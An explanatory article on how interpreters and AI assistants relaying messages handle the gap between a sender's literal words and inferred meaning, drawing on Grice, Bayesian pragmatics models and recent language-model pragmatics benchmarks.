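# Rendering a speaker's inferred intent instead of their literal words

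## What a speaker says, what the speaker means, and what a relay passes on

A relay is a person or system that passes a message from a sender to a recipient. Examples include court interpreters, secretaries, journalists who report what a minister said, and AI assistants that text a colleague for their user. A relay has the sender's words and some idea of the intended meaning, which is what the sender wanted the recipient to understand. Usually the two match closely enough that the relay has nothing to decide. When they differ because the sender misspoke, hinted or left something out, the relay can either keep to the words or replace them with its own interpretation of what the sender meant.

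A relay makes a *substitution* when it replaces the speaker's words with its own reading of them. A substitution is silent when neither the sender nor the recipient learns of it. It is marked when the recipient can see that it happened and has access to the original words, or at least to the relay's doubt about them. Interpreters have long faced the question of when a relay may substitute, and people who build AI assistants now face it too. Both groups need the distinction, from the philosophy of language, between what a speaker says and what the speaker means.

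### Saying and meaning

The distinction goes back to lectures that the philosopher H. P. Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, ties what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words. One of his examples is "He is in the grip of a vice". Anyone who knows English can tell that some male creature either has a bad habit he can't shake or has part of himself stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, a hearer also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker was talking, and which sense of "vice" applies. Literal meaning is therefore what the words conventionally mean, with names and pronouns filled in from context, so even a relay that passes on only the literal meaning has to do some interpreting.

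A speaker can mean much more than they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb replies, "I have to work." Barb means that she isn't going, though she doesn't say so. Grice called something a speaker communicates without saying it an *implicature*. On his account, Alan works out what Barb means by assuming that she is trying to contribute what the conversation calls for. Her remark would answer his question only if she thought that work prevented her from going, and she can expect him to see that.

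The hint isn't part of the literal meaning, so Barb can take it back without contradicting herself, as in "I have to work, but I'm coming anyway". In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann contrasts cases like this with "John is a bachelor, but he is married", where the second half contradicts the first. The cancellation test is to add "but not p", or "I don't mean to imply that p", and see whether the result is a contradiction. Grice also allowed that the setting can cancel a hint. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same four words would have carried no hint about a party.

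The test has exceptions. Someone who answers "Did you drive somewhere yesterday?" with "I drove to Ithaca" implicates that they drove somewhere, but they can't cancel that implicature because it also follows from the words. Grice did not treat passing the test as proof of an implicature. The test is still useful for a relay because it separates what the sender's words commit them to from what they could still disown.

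A hearer works out an implicature by asking what would explain the speaker's remark. Grice also observed that there may be several explanations, sometimes an open list of them, and he thought that what the speaker implicated is then indeterminate. Barb might mean that she can't come, that she will be late, or that she would rather not come and wants a polite excuse. If Alan then tells Paul "Barb can't make it", he has chosen the first of these meanings.

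### The forms a relayed message can take

Direct quotation is the form closest to the speaker. It is supposed to give the exact words, though in conversation it rarely does. People who say "and she was like, no way" are giving the gist and the manner. An indirect report keeps the content but shifts it to the reporter's point of view, so "I'll come to your party tomorrow" becomes "She said she would come to his party the next day". The reporter can change the wording as long as the meaning stays the same.

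If a user said "tell Bob I love him", most early voice assistants sent Bob the words "I love him". In *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants*, Lee, Zu and colleagues (2020) built a system at Amazon to reword such messages for the recipient. Their rule-based version first classifies the message as a statement, a yes-or-no question, a "wh-" question or a request. It then swaps the pronouns, corrects the verbs and word order, and adds the sender's name and a suitable reporting verb at the front, to produce messages such as "Joe asks if you are coming for dinner".

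Rewording a message for its recipient involves guesses about meaning as well as grammar. In "ask Bob if he's coming", "he" is probably Bob, but it could be Bob's brother. For their dataset of 46,565 examples, Lee and colleagues assumed that an ambiguous "he" or "she" meant the recipient. They also counted an output as faithful only if it preserved the fact that the assistant was passing on someone else's message. One of their suggested outputs, "Joe is running late", leaves that out, so Bob could think the assistant had worked it out from Joe's location.

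A paraphrase puts the same content into other words of the same language. Implicatures mostly survive this because they depend more on what the speaker said than on how it was phrased. For example, "I'm not free that night" would have told Alan much the same as "I have to work". But an implicature can be lost when it depends on the phrasing. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer produced a series of sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home". The paraphrase "she sang 'Home Sweet Home'" would report the same facts without the insult.

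A relay that summarizes also decides what to leave out. An interpreter's summary may combine several utterances into one, including some by different people, and the recipient then cannot tell who said what.

Unlike other ways of relaying speech, translation keeps none of the original words. When a newspaper quotes a foreign minister's remark in English translation, the words inside the quotation marks are the translator's. The linguist Roman Jakobson (1959), in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, classed translation as a kind of reported speech, in which the translator recodes someone else's message and sends it on. He also showed why the recoding can't be neutral. Russian grammar requires a translator of "I hired a worker" to specify whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. To put "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and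 for more than two, the translator must pick one or write something clumsy like "either two or more than two brothers", which keeps the doubt but draws attention to a matter the speaker never raised. Ordinary vocabulary causes trouble too, since the standard Russian word for cheese doesn't cover cottage cheese.

So across languages "literal" can only mean *close*. A close rendering keeps as much of the original's content, ambiguities and tone as the target language allows, which is not always much. Jakobson warned that an isolated sentence translated back and forth between English and Russian often enough could lose its initial content altogether, though he added that a rich context reduces the loss.

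### Four kinds of substitution

In December 2026 a manager tells an AI assistant, "Tell Priya I need the report by Thursday the 11th," but the 11th is a Friday. The assistant could depart from the manager's words in four ways, only one of which involves the date.

*Correcting a slip* means replacing words that the sender would take back if they noticed them. Here the assistant would change either the weekday or the number. The cancellation test distinguishes a slip from an implicature. Barb can add that she is coming after all without taking back anything she said, but the manager has to withdraw either "Thursday" or "the 11th", because the two don't match this month.

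*Filling a gap* adds something the sender left out, typically because the recipient would know it anyway. The assistant might write "the quarterly sales report" where the manager said "the report". If Priya owes the manager two reports, the assistant has decided which one is urgent. The line between filling a gap and conveying literal meaning is blurry, since literal meaning already includes whom "he" refers to. The practical difference is that when a relay writes the answer into the message, the recipient can no longer work it out independently.

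*Spelling out a hint* turns an implicature into a statement. Suppose Priya's last two reports came in late and the manager stressed the word "need". The assistant could add "and please don't be late this time", which may be exactly what the manager meant.

*Changing the tone* keeps the content but alters how blunt, warm or forceful it sounds, as in "Could you possibly let me have the report by...". In practice, the content sometimes changes too. *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility* (Wadensjö, 1995) analyses an interview at a Swedish police station with a Russian-speaking gynaecologist, given the name Alisa, who was applying for a residence permit. Alisa remarked that medicine in Sweden was probably not as developed as in the Soviet Union. The interpreter, Ilona, told the officer in Swedish that medical development was "not at the same level" as in the USSR. Wadensjö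 reads this as moderation that potentially saved face on both sides. Ilona's version also left out which country was ahead. Alisa had just been talking about having to retrain, so the officer could easily have taken the remark as a compliment to Swedish medicine.

The slip in the date leaves the assistant with five options.

| What the assistant does | What Priya receives | What Priya can tell from it |
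|---|---|---|
| Repeats the words | "Your manager needs the report by Thursday the 11th." | That day and date clash, if she looks at a calendar |
| Trusts the weekday | "Your manager needs the report by Thursday the 10th." | Nothing; the message looks fine |
| Trusts the number | "Your manager needs the report by Friday the 11th." | Nothing; the message looks fine |
| Asks the manager first | Nothing yet, then the date the manager confirms | The right deadline, a little later |
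| Flags the mismatch | "Your manager said 'Thursday the 11th', but the 11th is a Friday." | The original words and the doubt about them |

The second and third rows are silent substitutions, assuming the assistant doesn't tell the manager about the change either. They give Priya different deadlines, and each reads like an ordinary, correct message. The manager might also have meant the 11th of February 2027, which is a Thursday, after looking at the wrong page of the calendar. That's unlikely for an urgent report, but the words don't rule it out.

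### Three parties, and three ways of being the speaker

"Tell Priya..." is an instruction, like "Put the report deadline in my calendar", and the mismatch would trouble the assistant in either case. But the manager who asked for a calendar entry can open the calendar, see the 10th, and confirm or correct it. A relayed message goes to someone else. The manager remembers saying one thing, Priya reads another, and only the assistant has seen both versions, which is a large part of why relay errors can go unnoticed. Wadensjö makes the same point about interpreters, who are potentially the only people in the room able to understand everything said.

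The other difference is who is responsible for the words. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguishes three roles that people usually combine when they say "the speaker". The *animator* voices the words. The *author* chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and whom they commit. In casual conversation one person fills all three roles. Different people fill them when a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter composed for a head of state, an example from *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004).

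Goffman mentions simultaneous translation as a case of speaking for someone else and in someone else's words. The interpreter does speak for someone else, but Jakobson's account of translation makes it hard to accept that the words are also someone else's, because the interpreter chooses every word the recipient hears. An interpreter who stays close to the original is better described as the author of the wording but not of the sentiments, and the original speaker remains the principal.

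The police interview shows how quickly these roles can shift. Alisa had said, in Russian, that she would have to retrain, and Ilona used the matching Swedish expression. To the officer, it suggested an entirely different profession, and a few turns later he asked whether she meant learning Swedish or taking a refresher course. Ilona answered without putting the question to Alisa. She first took the blame for the expression, then assured him that "this was just what she had in mind". Until then Ilona had been voicing Alisa's answers, but she composed this one herself, which made Alisa the principal of an answer she had not given. Alisa could correct the officer's understanding only when his report was read aloud at the end. Ilona decided afterwards that her translation had been right, and told Wadensjö how much it irritated her to have backed down so fast.

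The roles also distinguish the assistant's options. If it passes on "Thursday the 11th", the manager is both author and principal of the deadline. If it sends "Friday the 11th", the assistant is the author of the date, but the manager is still the principal. Priya will plan around Friday and feel entitled to, because as far as she knows the manager set that deadline. If the assistant flags the mismatch, the remark about the calendar is its own, and Priya can see that.

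Much of the writing about AI and messages doesn't separate these cases. Hancock and colleagues' definition of AI-mediated communication, as given in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), covers any agent that modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf, so it includes both a pronoun swap and a ghostwritten apology. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that most existing tools generate content instead of mediating, and that even the collaborative ones treat the language model as a co-author. A co-author is fine for a manager who wants help with the wording and reads the draft before sending it, but a manager who says "Tell Priya" doesn't review a draft.

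## Working out what the sender meant

A relay has to infer the intended meaning before passing it on, and how it does so depends on whether the sender chose the words deliberately. Barb chose to say "I have to work", so Alan can consider why she said that instead of a plain "yes". The manager who said "Thursday the 11th", in a month when the 11th isn't a Thursday, made a mistake, so the assistant has to work out what the manager was trying to say and how it came out wrong. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of both kinds of reasoning. These models assign probabilities to several possible meanings, so a relay that reasons this way still has to decide what to write.

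### Why these words and not others

Grice described in prose how a hearer works out a hint. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of his account into arithmetic. Researchers now call this approach the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain it with a small game. Alice and Bob look at three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. One is Alice's friend, and she can tell Bob either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". She says "my friend has glasses". That is true of two faces, but most people take her to mean the one with only glasses.

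The model gets to the same answer by way of two imaginary people. The first is a *literal listener*, who believes what the words say and nothing more. For a message u and a possible friend w:

Literal(w | u) ∝ True(u, w) × P(w)

True(u, w) is 1 if the message is true of that face and 0 if it isn't. P(w) is the prior, meaning how likely that face was before Alice spoke. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The second imaginary person is a *speaker*, who prefers messages that would steer the literal listener to the right face:

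Speaker(u | w) ∝ Literal(w | u)^α

The number α sets how consistently the speaker goes for the best message. Bob is the *pragmatic listener*, who works back from the message to the face that would have led Alice to choose it:

Listener(w | u) ∝ Speaker(u | w) × P(w)

With all three faces equally likely at the start and α set to 1, the numbers come out like this:

| | Hat and glasses | Glasses only | Neither |
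|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "hat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal listener hears "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "glasses" for this face | 1/3 | 1 | neither message is true |
| Pragmatic listener hears "glasses" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The hint comes from the third row. For the face with the hat, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, which scale to 2/3 and 1/3. For the glasses-only face, "glasses" is the only true thing Alice can say. Bob compares 1/3 with 1 and gives the glasses-only face a probability of 3/4. If α is 4, a speaker with the hat face in mind would say "glasses" only one time in 17, and Bob's confidence rises to about 94%. His conclusion also depends on what he expected beforehand. With α back at 1, if he had thought the friend with the hat three times as likely as the friend without, the same message would lead him to give the hat face a probability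 of 56%.

Frank and Goodman tested their version by having people bet on the answers to similar puzzles with coloured shapes. One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. To measure the prior, a third group bet on the object knowing only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. The model's predictions correlated with the speaker bets at 0.98 and with the listener bets at 0.99. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when they left out the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. The prior alone predicted the listener bets very poorly.

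That is a very good fit, but for one-word messages with a handful of visible alternatives. Goodman and Frank point out that RSA describes what listeners assume about speakers, and that the assumption may be optimistic because real speakers are often egocentric and make mistakes. In the game with the faces, helpful speakers often say "glasses and no hat" instead of trusting the listener to work it out. A relay also has to guess which alternatives the sender considered. When the manager says "I need the report", "need" suggests impatience only if the manager would otherwise have said "I'd like". If a user writes "need" in every message, an assistant should not treat it as a sign of impatience.

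### When the words are a slip

RSA takes it for granted that senders say what they chose to say. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, dropped that assumption. They treated language as a noisy channel, an engineer's term for a line that sometimes garbles what goes through it. The reader then weighs each thing the sender might have meant using Bayes' rule:

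P(meant | heard) ∝ P(heard | meant) × P(meant)

One of the standard test sentences is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Literally, the candle receives the daughter, but many people understand that the daughter received the candle, as if a "to" were missing. P(meant) is much higher for their reading, since people give candles to daughters and not the reverse. P(heard | meant) counts against it only slightly, because dropping a short word is a common mistake. Gibson and colleagues also predicted that readers would make fewer such repairs when a source often says absurd things, and their experiments supported this.

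Noise can come from sources other than the sender. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* also mentions background conversation in a café and lapses of attention. If an assistant works from a speech transcript, the transcription could also have introduced a mistaken "11th".

The rule can be applied to the manager's message, using invented numbers. Suppose the assistant knows enough about the project to give Thursday the 10th a 60% chance of being the real deadline and Friday the 11th a 40% chance. Suppose also that this manager gets the number wrong in 3% of dates and the weekday wrong in 1%. A manager who meant the 10th must have got the number wrong, which has a weight of 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018. A manager who meant Friday must have got the weekday wrong, which has a weight of 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004. The probability that the manager meant Thursday is then

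0.018 / (0.018 + 0.004) ≈ 0.82

The answer depends heavily on the slip rates. If this manager confuses weekdays more often than numbers, so that the 3% and the 1% are swapped, the answer drops to 0.33 and the assistant should lean towards Friday. Few assistants will have good figures for these rates, and asking the manager for an estimate may not help much, since senders tend to overrate their own clarity. The calculation also leaves out the 11th of February 2027, which is a Thursday. Even with a prior of only one in a thousand, that date ends up with about 4% of the probability, because it is the only reading that needs no slip.

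A relay that acts on the 82% and sends "Thursday the 10th" will be wrong in two cases out of eleven, and the wrong messages will look as good as the right ones.

Psychologists agree that people get the wrong literal meaning from sentences like the one about the candle, but they disagree about how. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some accounts place the error in comprehension, while others hold that people understand the sentence correctly and make the error afterwards, when the experimental task requires them to use what they understood. If the second view is right, a relay could understand a strange message correctly and still normalise it when passing it on.

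Roger Levy, who helped develop the noisy-channel account, said in Medical Xpress's *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* (2013) that comprehension always involves error correction and that "most of the time we don't even notice it". So a person relaying a message can change its wording without telling the recipient, because they haven't noticed the change themselves.

Language models make similar repairs without being told to. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small models on clean number sequences and found that the models could often continue sequences correctly even when they were damaged. They also deleted, replaced and misspelled words in questions for five existing models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models failed more often as the damage increased, and an answer might give no sign that the model had misread the question. However, a simple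 classifier using only the activity in a model's first layer could often predict which inputs the model would get wrong. It scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which might be enough to help a relay decide when to check with the sender. Every damaged question still had one known right answer, which the assistant doesn't have for "Thursday the 11th".

Doing a second task at the same time seems to make the problem worse. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models arithmetic to do while they read. When asked whether an implausible sentence meant the implausible thing it said, the models wrongly answered no much more often than they did without the arithmetic. A relay usually has other tasks too, such as drafting the message or looking up the recipient.

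### How far to trust the sender's wording

The 3% and 1% rates are for one manager, and another sender would have different rates. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) accounts for this by adding three beliefs about the speaker to Bayes' rule. *Identity* covers what someone of this kind tends to mean and which words they use for it. For example, "bonnet" means part of a car to a British speaker and a hat to an American. *Knowledge* is how closely the speaker's messages match what a well-informed person would say. *Fidelity*, written Φ, is how reliably the speaker's words match the standard form of what they mean.

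Listeners give a speaker's words more weight when they judge the speaker's fidelity to be higher. Wu and Cai's formula represents fidelity as Φ, the probability that an utterance comes out close to its standard form rather than as something unrelated. In their illustration, the words favour the literal reading over a nearby alternative by about seventy to one when Φ is 0.92, but by only about four to one when Φ is 0.18. If the alternative was ten times as plausible to begin with, the literal reading of the same sentence still wins by about seven to one for the reliable speaker, but loses by about ten to four for the unreliable one.

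Wu and Cai review several experiments in which listeners behave this way. In a 2017 study by Gibson and others, people were more likely to supply the missing "to" in the sentence about the candle when they heard it in a strong foreign accent than when they heard it from a native speaker. The accent made no difference for sentences that needed two changes to make sense. People also adjust to the kind of mistake a source makes. Ryskin and colleagues (2018) had readers correct what they took to be transcripts, and those who had already seen swapped words were more likely to reverse "the oven cleaned the grandmother" than those who had seen a mixture of errors.

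Listeners who infer what a speaker meant can replace a correct word with the one they expected. In an experiment by Lev-Ari (2015), listeners had been clicking on pictures of imaginary creatures when a voice told them to click on the ferry. "Ferry" and "fairy" sound the same in the local dialect, and the screen showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners chose the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made grammatical mistakes earlier. A relay that infers intent in the same way will make the most substitutions for people who seem least fluent, including when they have said exactly what they meant.

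Doubts about a speaker don't always push listeners away from the literal meaning, though. People who hear "pick up the tall cup" normally infer that there is also a short one, and look for the pair. When Grodner and Sedivy (2011) described a speaker as having an impairment that affected language, and had that speaker mislabel things, listeners stopped drawing this inference. So when a speaker seems unreliable, listeners correct more slips but pick up fewer hints. This fits RSA, in which picking up a hint depends on believing that the speaker chose the words for a reason.

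Discounting the words also helps only if the listener has some idea of what the speaker is likely to mean. Without one, Wu and Cai note, distrusting the words can at most leave the listener undecided. Their model is still a proposal. It accounts for experiments that others had already run, and they chose the numbers in their illustrations for convenience.

### Too literal, or too much read in

A language model can read a message too literally and miss something the sender wanted the recipient to know, for example by taking Barb's "I have to work" as news about her week and expecting her at the party. It can also read too much into a message and attribute to the sender something they never meant, for example by concluding that Barb can't stand Paul. Tests of language models differ in which of these mistakes they can detect.

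*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a test question that distinguishes reading a remark too literally from reading too much into it. You ask Betsy how Alex did at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected answer is that the performance was dull. Choosing "Alex sang a song" is too literal, while choosing "Betsy is in love with Alex" reads far too much into her reply.

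The best-known early test could not make this distinction. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), Ruis, Khan and colleagues used 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no, such as "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and "I have to work". For most models, they checked whether the model assigned the text a higher probability when it ended with "which means no" or "which means yes". People averaged 86.2% correct. Models without instruction training stayed around 60%, where chance is 50%, while GPT-4 reached 81.8%, and 86.5% when it reasoned step by step.

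Those scores are old, but the test is still in use, and not all newer models do well on it. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese published in November, reused the material. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash got 85.8% in English with its built-in reasoning turned off or down, about the same as Ruis and colleagues' human average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also from 2026, got only 65.8%.

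A yes-or-no format can't capture everything a reply means. One exchange that GPT-4 kept getting wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and "You can't rely on it." The expected answer is yes, there is a bus. A model that says no has read too much into the warning, but it is marked wrong just as it would be for reading too literally. A relay that passes on only "yes" omits the warning, which was the useful part. Ruis and colleagues give another example that doesn't fit the format. Asked "Can I use your stapler?", someone says, "Here's the key to my office." The reply means yes, and also that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked.

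For most of the other question types in PILAPS, Cao and colleagues labelled each wrong answer by the kind of mistake it represents, to see how eight models went wrong as well as how often. On short, purpose-written English scenarios, 79% of the models' errors came from taking the words literally. The researchers also gave ten native speakers of each language 60 longer items from television comedies in that language. On the English items, Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the people at all three tasks, scoring 95% on irony, for example, against their 85%. Most of the other models did worse than the people, and the models' errors were more often literal than the people's. In the Chinese questions about remarks that break a conversational rule to make a point, 36% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 17% of the people's. People who got these questions wrong had usually inferred a different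 hidden meaning.

Prompting the models to consider the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of their errors that were literal readings, but some errors shifted to wrong hidden meanings or to answers barely related to the speaker's point. So a developer who trains or prompts an assistant to be less literal may just get a different kind of mistake. PILAPS can detect when a model misses a hint and, in some tasks, when it infers the wrong one. It is less useful for detecting when a model reads a hint into a plain remark, because Cao and colleagues analysed these errors on questions where the speaker did mean something beyond the words.

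*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, May 2026) comes closer to that. Arai and Ren kept a question fixed and changed the situation. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a telling-off when a stern father says it to a daughter playing a game, and a confession when a panicked student says it to classmates. Models had to choose among five readings. One was the plain question, and most of the others would be right in a different situation. On 400 hard items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, compared with 88% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%.

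Many of the errors came from reading too much into what was said. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took this as a request to turn it down, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Arai and Ren call the first error attributing bad intent and the second fixating on a detail, and either would do damage in a relayed message.

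The gap between people and models on these items is probably smaller than it looks. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, which raises the human score, and picked the hard ones partly because people had disagreed with the answer the generating model intended. On the full set, GPT-4o got 82%. The twelve models also date from 2025 or earlier. Prompts that told models to stay close to the evidence, or to be charitable, helped the smallest ones a lot. The best of these prompts, a step-by-step guide to the listener's reasoning, raised GPT-5-nano from about 41% to 73%, but larger models hardly changed.

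### Acting on the right reading

Choosing the right reading from a list is easier than writing a message that respects it. For example, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested how well models reject a question's false assumption in their own answers and how well they judge whether other answers reject it. Most did better at judging. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rejected false assumptions in 2% of its own answers to one set of questions but was right over 30% of the time as a judge.

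Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026) looks for the same gap inside the models. It uses messages about 60 things a person might have made, such as a birdhouse. Messages about the birdhouse all end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The earlier text shows either that the sender is proud of it and wants it recognised, or that they want blunt criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier to tell these apart using a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, taken just before the reply begins. For six open models from four families, the classifier correctly sorted essentially all the messages whose wording it had never seen. A classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance.

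The models didn't all act on the intent that the classifier could detect. When senders only wanted recognition, Llama-3.1-8B held back unrequested feedback 57% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 60% and Qwen2.5-3B 65%, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. The classifier could also identify intent from the models' internals when the sender only hinted at it, by mentioning that the thing was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. It was right 87% to 95% of the time in these cases, although the intent was also easier to infer from the words alone.

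Kwon closed much of the gap by adding a direction to the hidden states that pushed the model towards recognition, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65% to 98%. But it also made both of the smaller Qwen models largely ignore senders who had explicitly asked for criticism. In one of them, the share of those senders who received criticism fell from 77% to 7%. A vaguer approach, telling Qwen2.5-3B to "consider what this person is looking for", lowered its score from 65% to 45%.

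Kwon describes unrequested feedback as a response to only the literal words of the message, but it could equally be a response to a request that the model wrongly inferred. The test therefore shows whether a model acts on an intent, but doesn't cleanly separate these two kinds of misreading. It also covers only a few pairs of intentions, in models from 2024 or earlier. The test requires access to a model's hidden states, so nobody outside the companies that develop the strongest models can run it on them.

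*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, July 2026) uses a task in which a misreading has consequences. Three models act as Directors, each of which sees one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks. A fourth model, the Builder, sees none of the sides and has 20 turns to build the structure from their instructions. A single Builder that could see everything and had a tool suggesting suitable moves placed over 90% of the blocks correctly. When the Directors had to describe their private views to a GPT-4.1-mini Builder, the team typically added only 6 to 8 percentage points to what was on the board at the start.

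VanderHoeven and colleagues told some Builders to take each message at face value and others to consider how well it met Grice's four maxims, which call on speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Directors, considering the maxims raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a borderline statistically significant difference. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors, it made almost no difference, perhaps because their instructions needed less interpretation. The improvement also depended on a tool that let the Builder estimate what each instruction would achieve before making a move. Without the tool, teams in which GPT-4.1-mini played every role made no progress when the Builder looked for the intended meaning.

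Irrelevant and inaccurate instructions led to more failed moves, but the models coped fairly well when a Director gave two instructions at once. GPT-5.4-mini turned more instructions into legal moves, but those moves were no more likely to be right. VanderHoeven and colleagues explain that a more capable listener can find a way to act on an inaccurate instruction, but the result won't be what the Director's view called for. Because they score the state of the board, their experiment can't distinguish a Builder that was too literal from one that read too much into the instructions.

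## What changes when a hint is passed on as a statement

Someone who passes on a hint can interpret it correctly and still change the message by stating it outright. Suppose Barb said "I have to work" and meant that she wasn't going to Paul's party. If Alan then tells Paul, "Barb said she isn't coming," he passes on what she wanted him to understand, but he also tells Paul that she said something she avoided saying.

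### When a report is true

Whether Alan's report is true depends on what "said" requires. In *On Saying That*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1968) analyzed the sentence "Galileo said that the earth moves". Galileo spoke Italian, so the report doesn't repeat his words, and something else must make it true. Davidson treated the report as two sentences: "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The word "that" refers to the reporter's own utterance of "The earth moves", and the report is true if Galileo once uttered something with the same import. Davidson calls two people whose utterances match in this way *samesayers*.

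Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects to the grammar of Davidson's account. "Galileo said that the Earth moved" is also a correct report, but "The Earth moved" on its own doesn't match Galileo's claim, so the two halves of the report can't be as independent as Davidson needs. The objection doesn't affect the idea of samesaying, which is what matters for a relay.

Samesayers don't need to use the same words. Davidson imagines a person who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that they squeeze two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes wrong to report that they said there was a hippopotamus, and "orange" would be a better word. There is no exact point at which this happens, because a listener can always decide that the speaker has strange beliefs about hippopotami rather than a strange use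 of the word. Davidson concludes that if one report is correct, so are others that don't mean quite the same thing.

Most philosophers have taken samesaying to mean that the report and the original share their content, and "I'm not coming" doesn't have the same content as "I have to work". Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, reply that everyday reporting is much looser. If a professor is asked whether Alice passed her exam and answers, "I didn't fail any students," it seems right to report that the professor said Alice passed. If someone leaves an awful philosophy talk and says with heavy sarcasm that it was really good, "He said he didn't like the talk much" is a true report, while "He said the talk was really good" can be false even though it is closer to his words. Replacing a word with a synonym can also make a report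 false. For example, a teacher who says "A fortnight is two weeks" has not told the class that two weeks are two weeks.

By this standard, "Barb said she isn't coming" can be true. But Cappelen and Lepore claim only that such reports are true in some contexts, because reporters choose what to convey for a particular audience. Alan's report seems fine if Paul is counting chairs, but false if Paul is hurt and wants to know whether Barb actually turned him down.

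Two replies try to keep a stricter sense of "said". *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) separates what someone says from what they literally say, and *What is meant by 'what is said'?* argues that the link between saying and content holds if "saying" has roughly Grice's sense. Cappelen and Lepore had anticipated something like this, and answered that in ordinary English "Did she literally say that?" is a question about her exact words. Whoever is right, the recipient of a relayed message usually can't tell which sense of "said" is meant, so Paul may take the word strictly when Alan meant it loosely.

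Paul can learn more from other verbs. "Barb meant that she isn't coming" suggests that Alan has interpreted her words, though not how much. Cappelen and Lepore note that people also use "it means" to explain jargon, as when someone sums up a politician's complicated tax plan with "It means he'll raise property taxes". "Barb implied that she isn't coming" tells Paul what she conveyed and also that she didn't say it, so he knows he could ask her. But it also draws attention to a hint she may have wanted to leave unremarked. "Barb said she has to work" leaves the inference to Paul, but he can't make it unless Alan also mentions the question she was answering.

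### Why people hint

People can lose something when their hints are restated outright. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) argue in *The logic of indirect speech* that speakers often have good reasons for being indirect. Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and wonders whether to bribe the police officer. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and would take the money, or honest and would make an arrest, so the driver says, "Maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here."

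In their model, q is the proportion of officers who are honest, c₀ the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest. A corrupt officer acts on a fairly vague offer. An honest officer needs a clearer offer before making an arrest, because innocent drivers sometimes say similar things and officers want to avoid a failed arrest. The driver's expected cost therefore depends on how direct the remark is. The last column uses invented figures, with half of all officers honest, a $50 bribe, a $200 ticket and a $5,000 arrest.

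| The driver's remark | Expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague for either officer to act on | c₁ | $200 |
| Clear enough for a corrupt officer but not an honest one | q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀ | $125 |
| Clear enough for both | q × c₂ + (1 − q) × c₀ | $2,525 |

The hint is cheapest because the two kinds of officer need different amounts of certainty before they act. If both were equally likely to act on any given remark, and that likelihood rose steadily with directness, a hint would never be the driver's best choice. The driver would do best to make an open offer if q were below (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), about 3% with these figures, and to stay silent if q were above it.

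An interpreter who understood the driver perfectly and told the officer "He's offering you a bribe" would raise the driver's expected cost from $125 to $2,525, though the officer might be grateful. Pinker and colleagues use the example to argue that indirect speech isn't always cooperative, since the driver is using vague wording to frustrate an honest officer. Preserving a hint therefore doesn't necessarily help everyone in the conversation.

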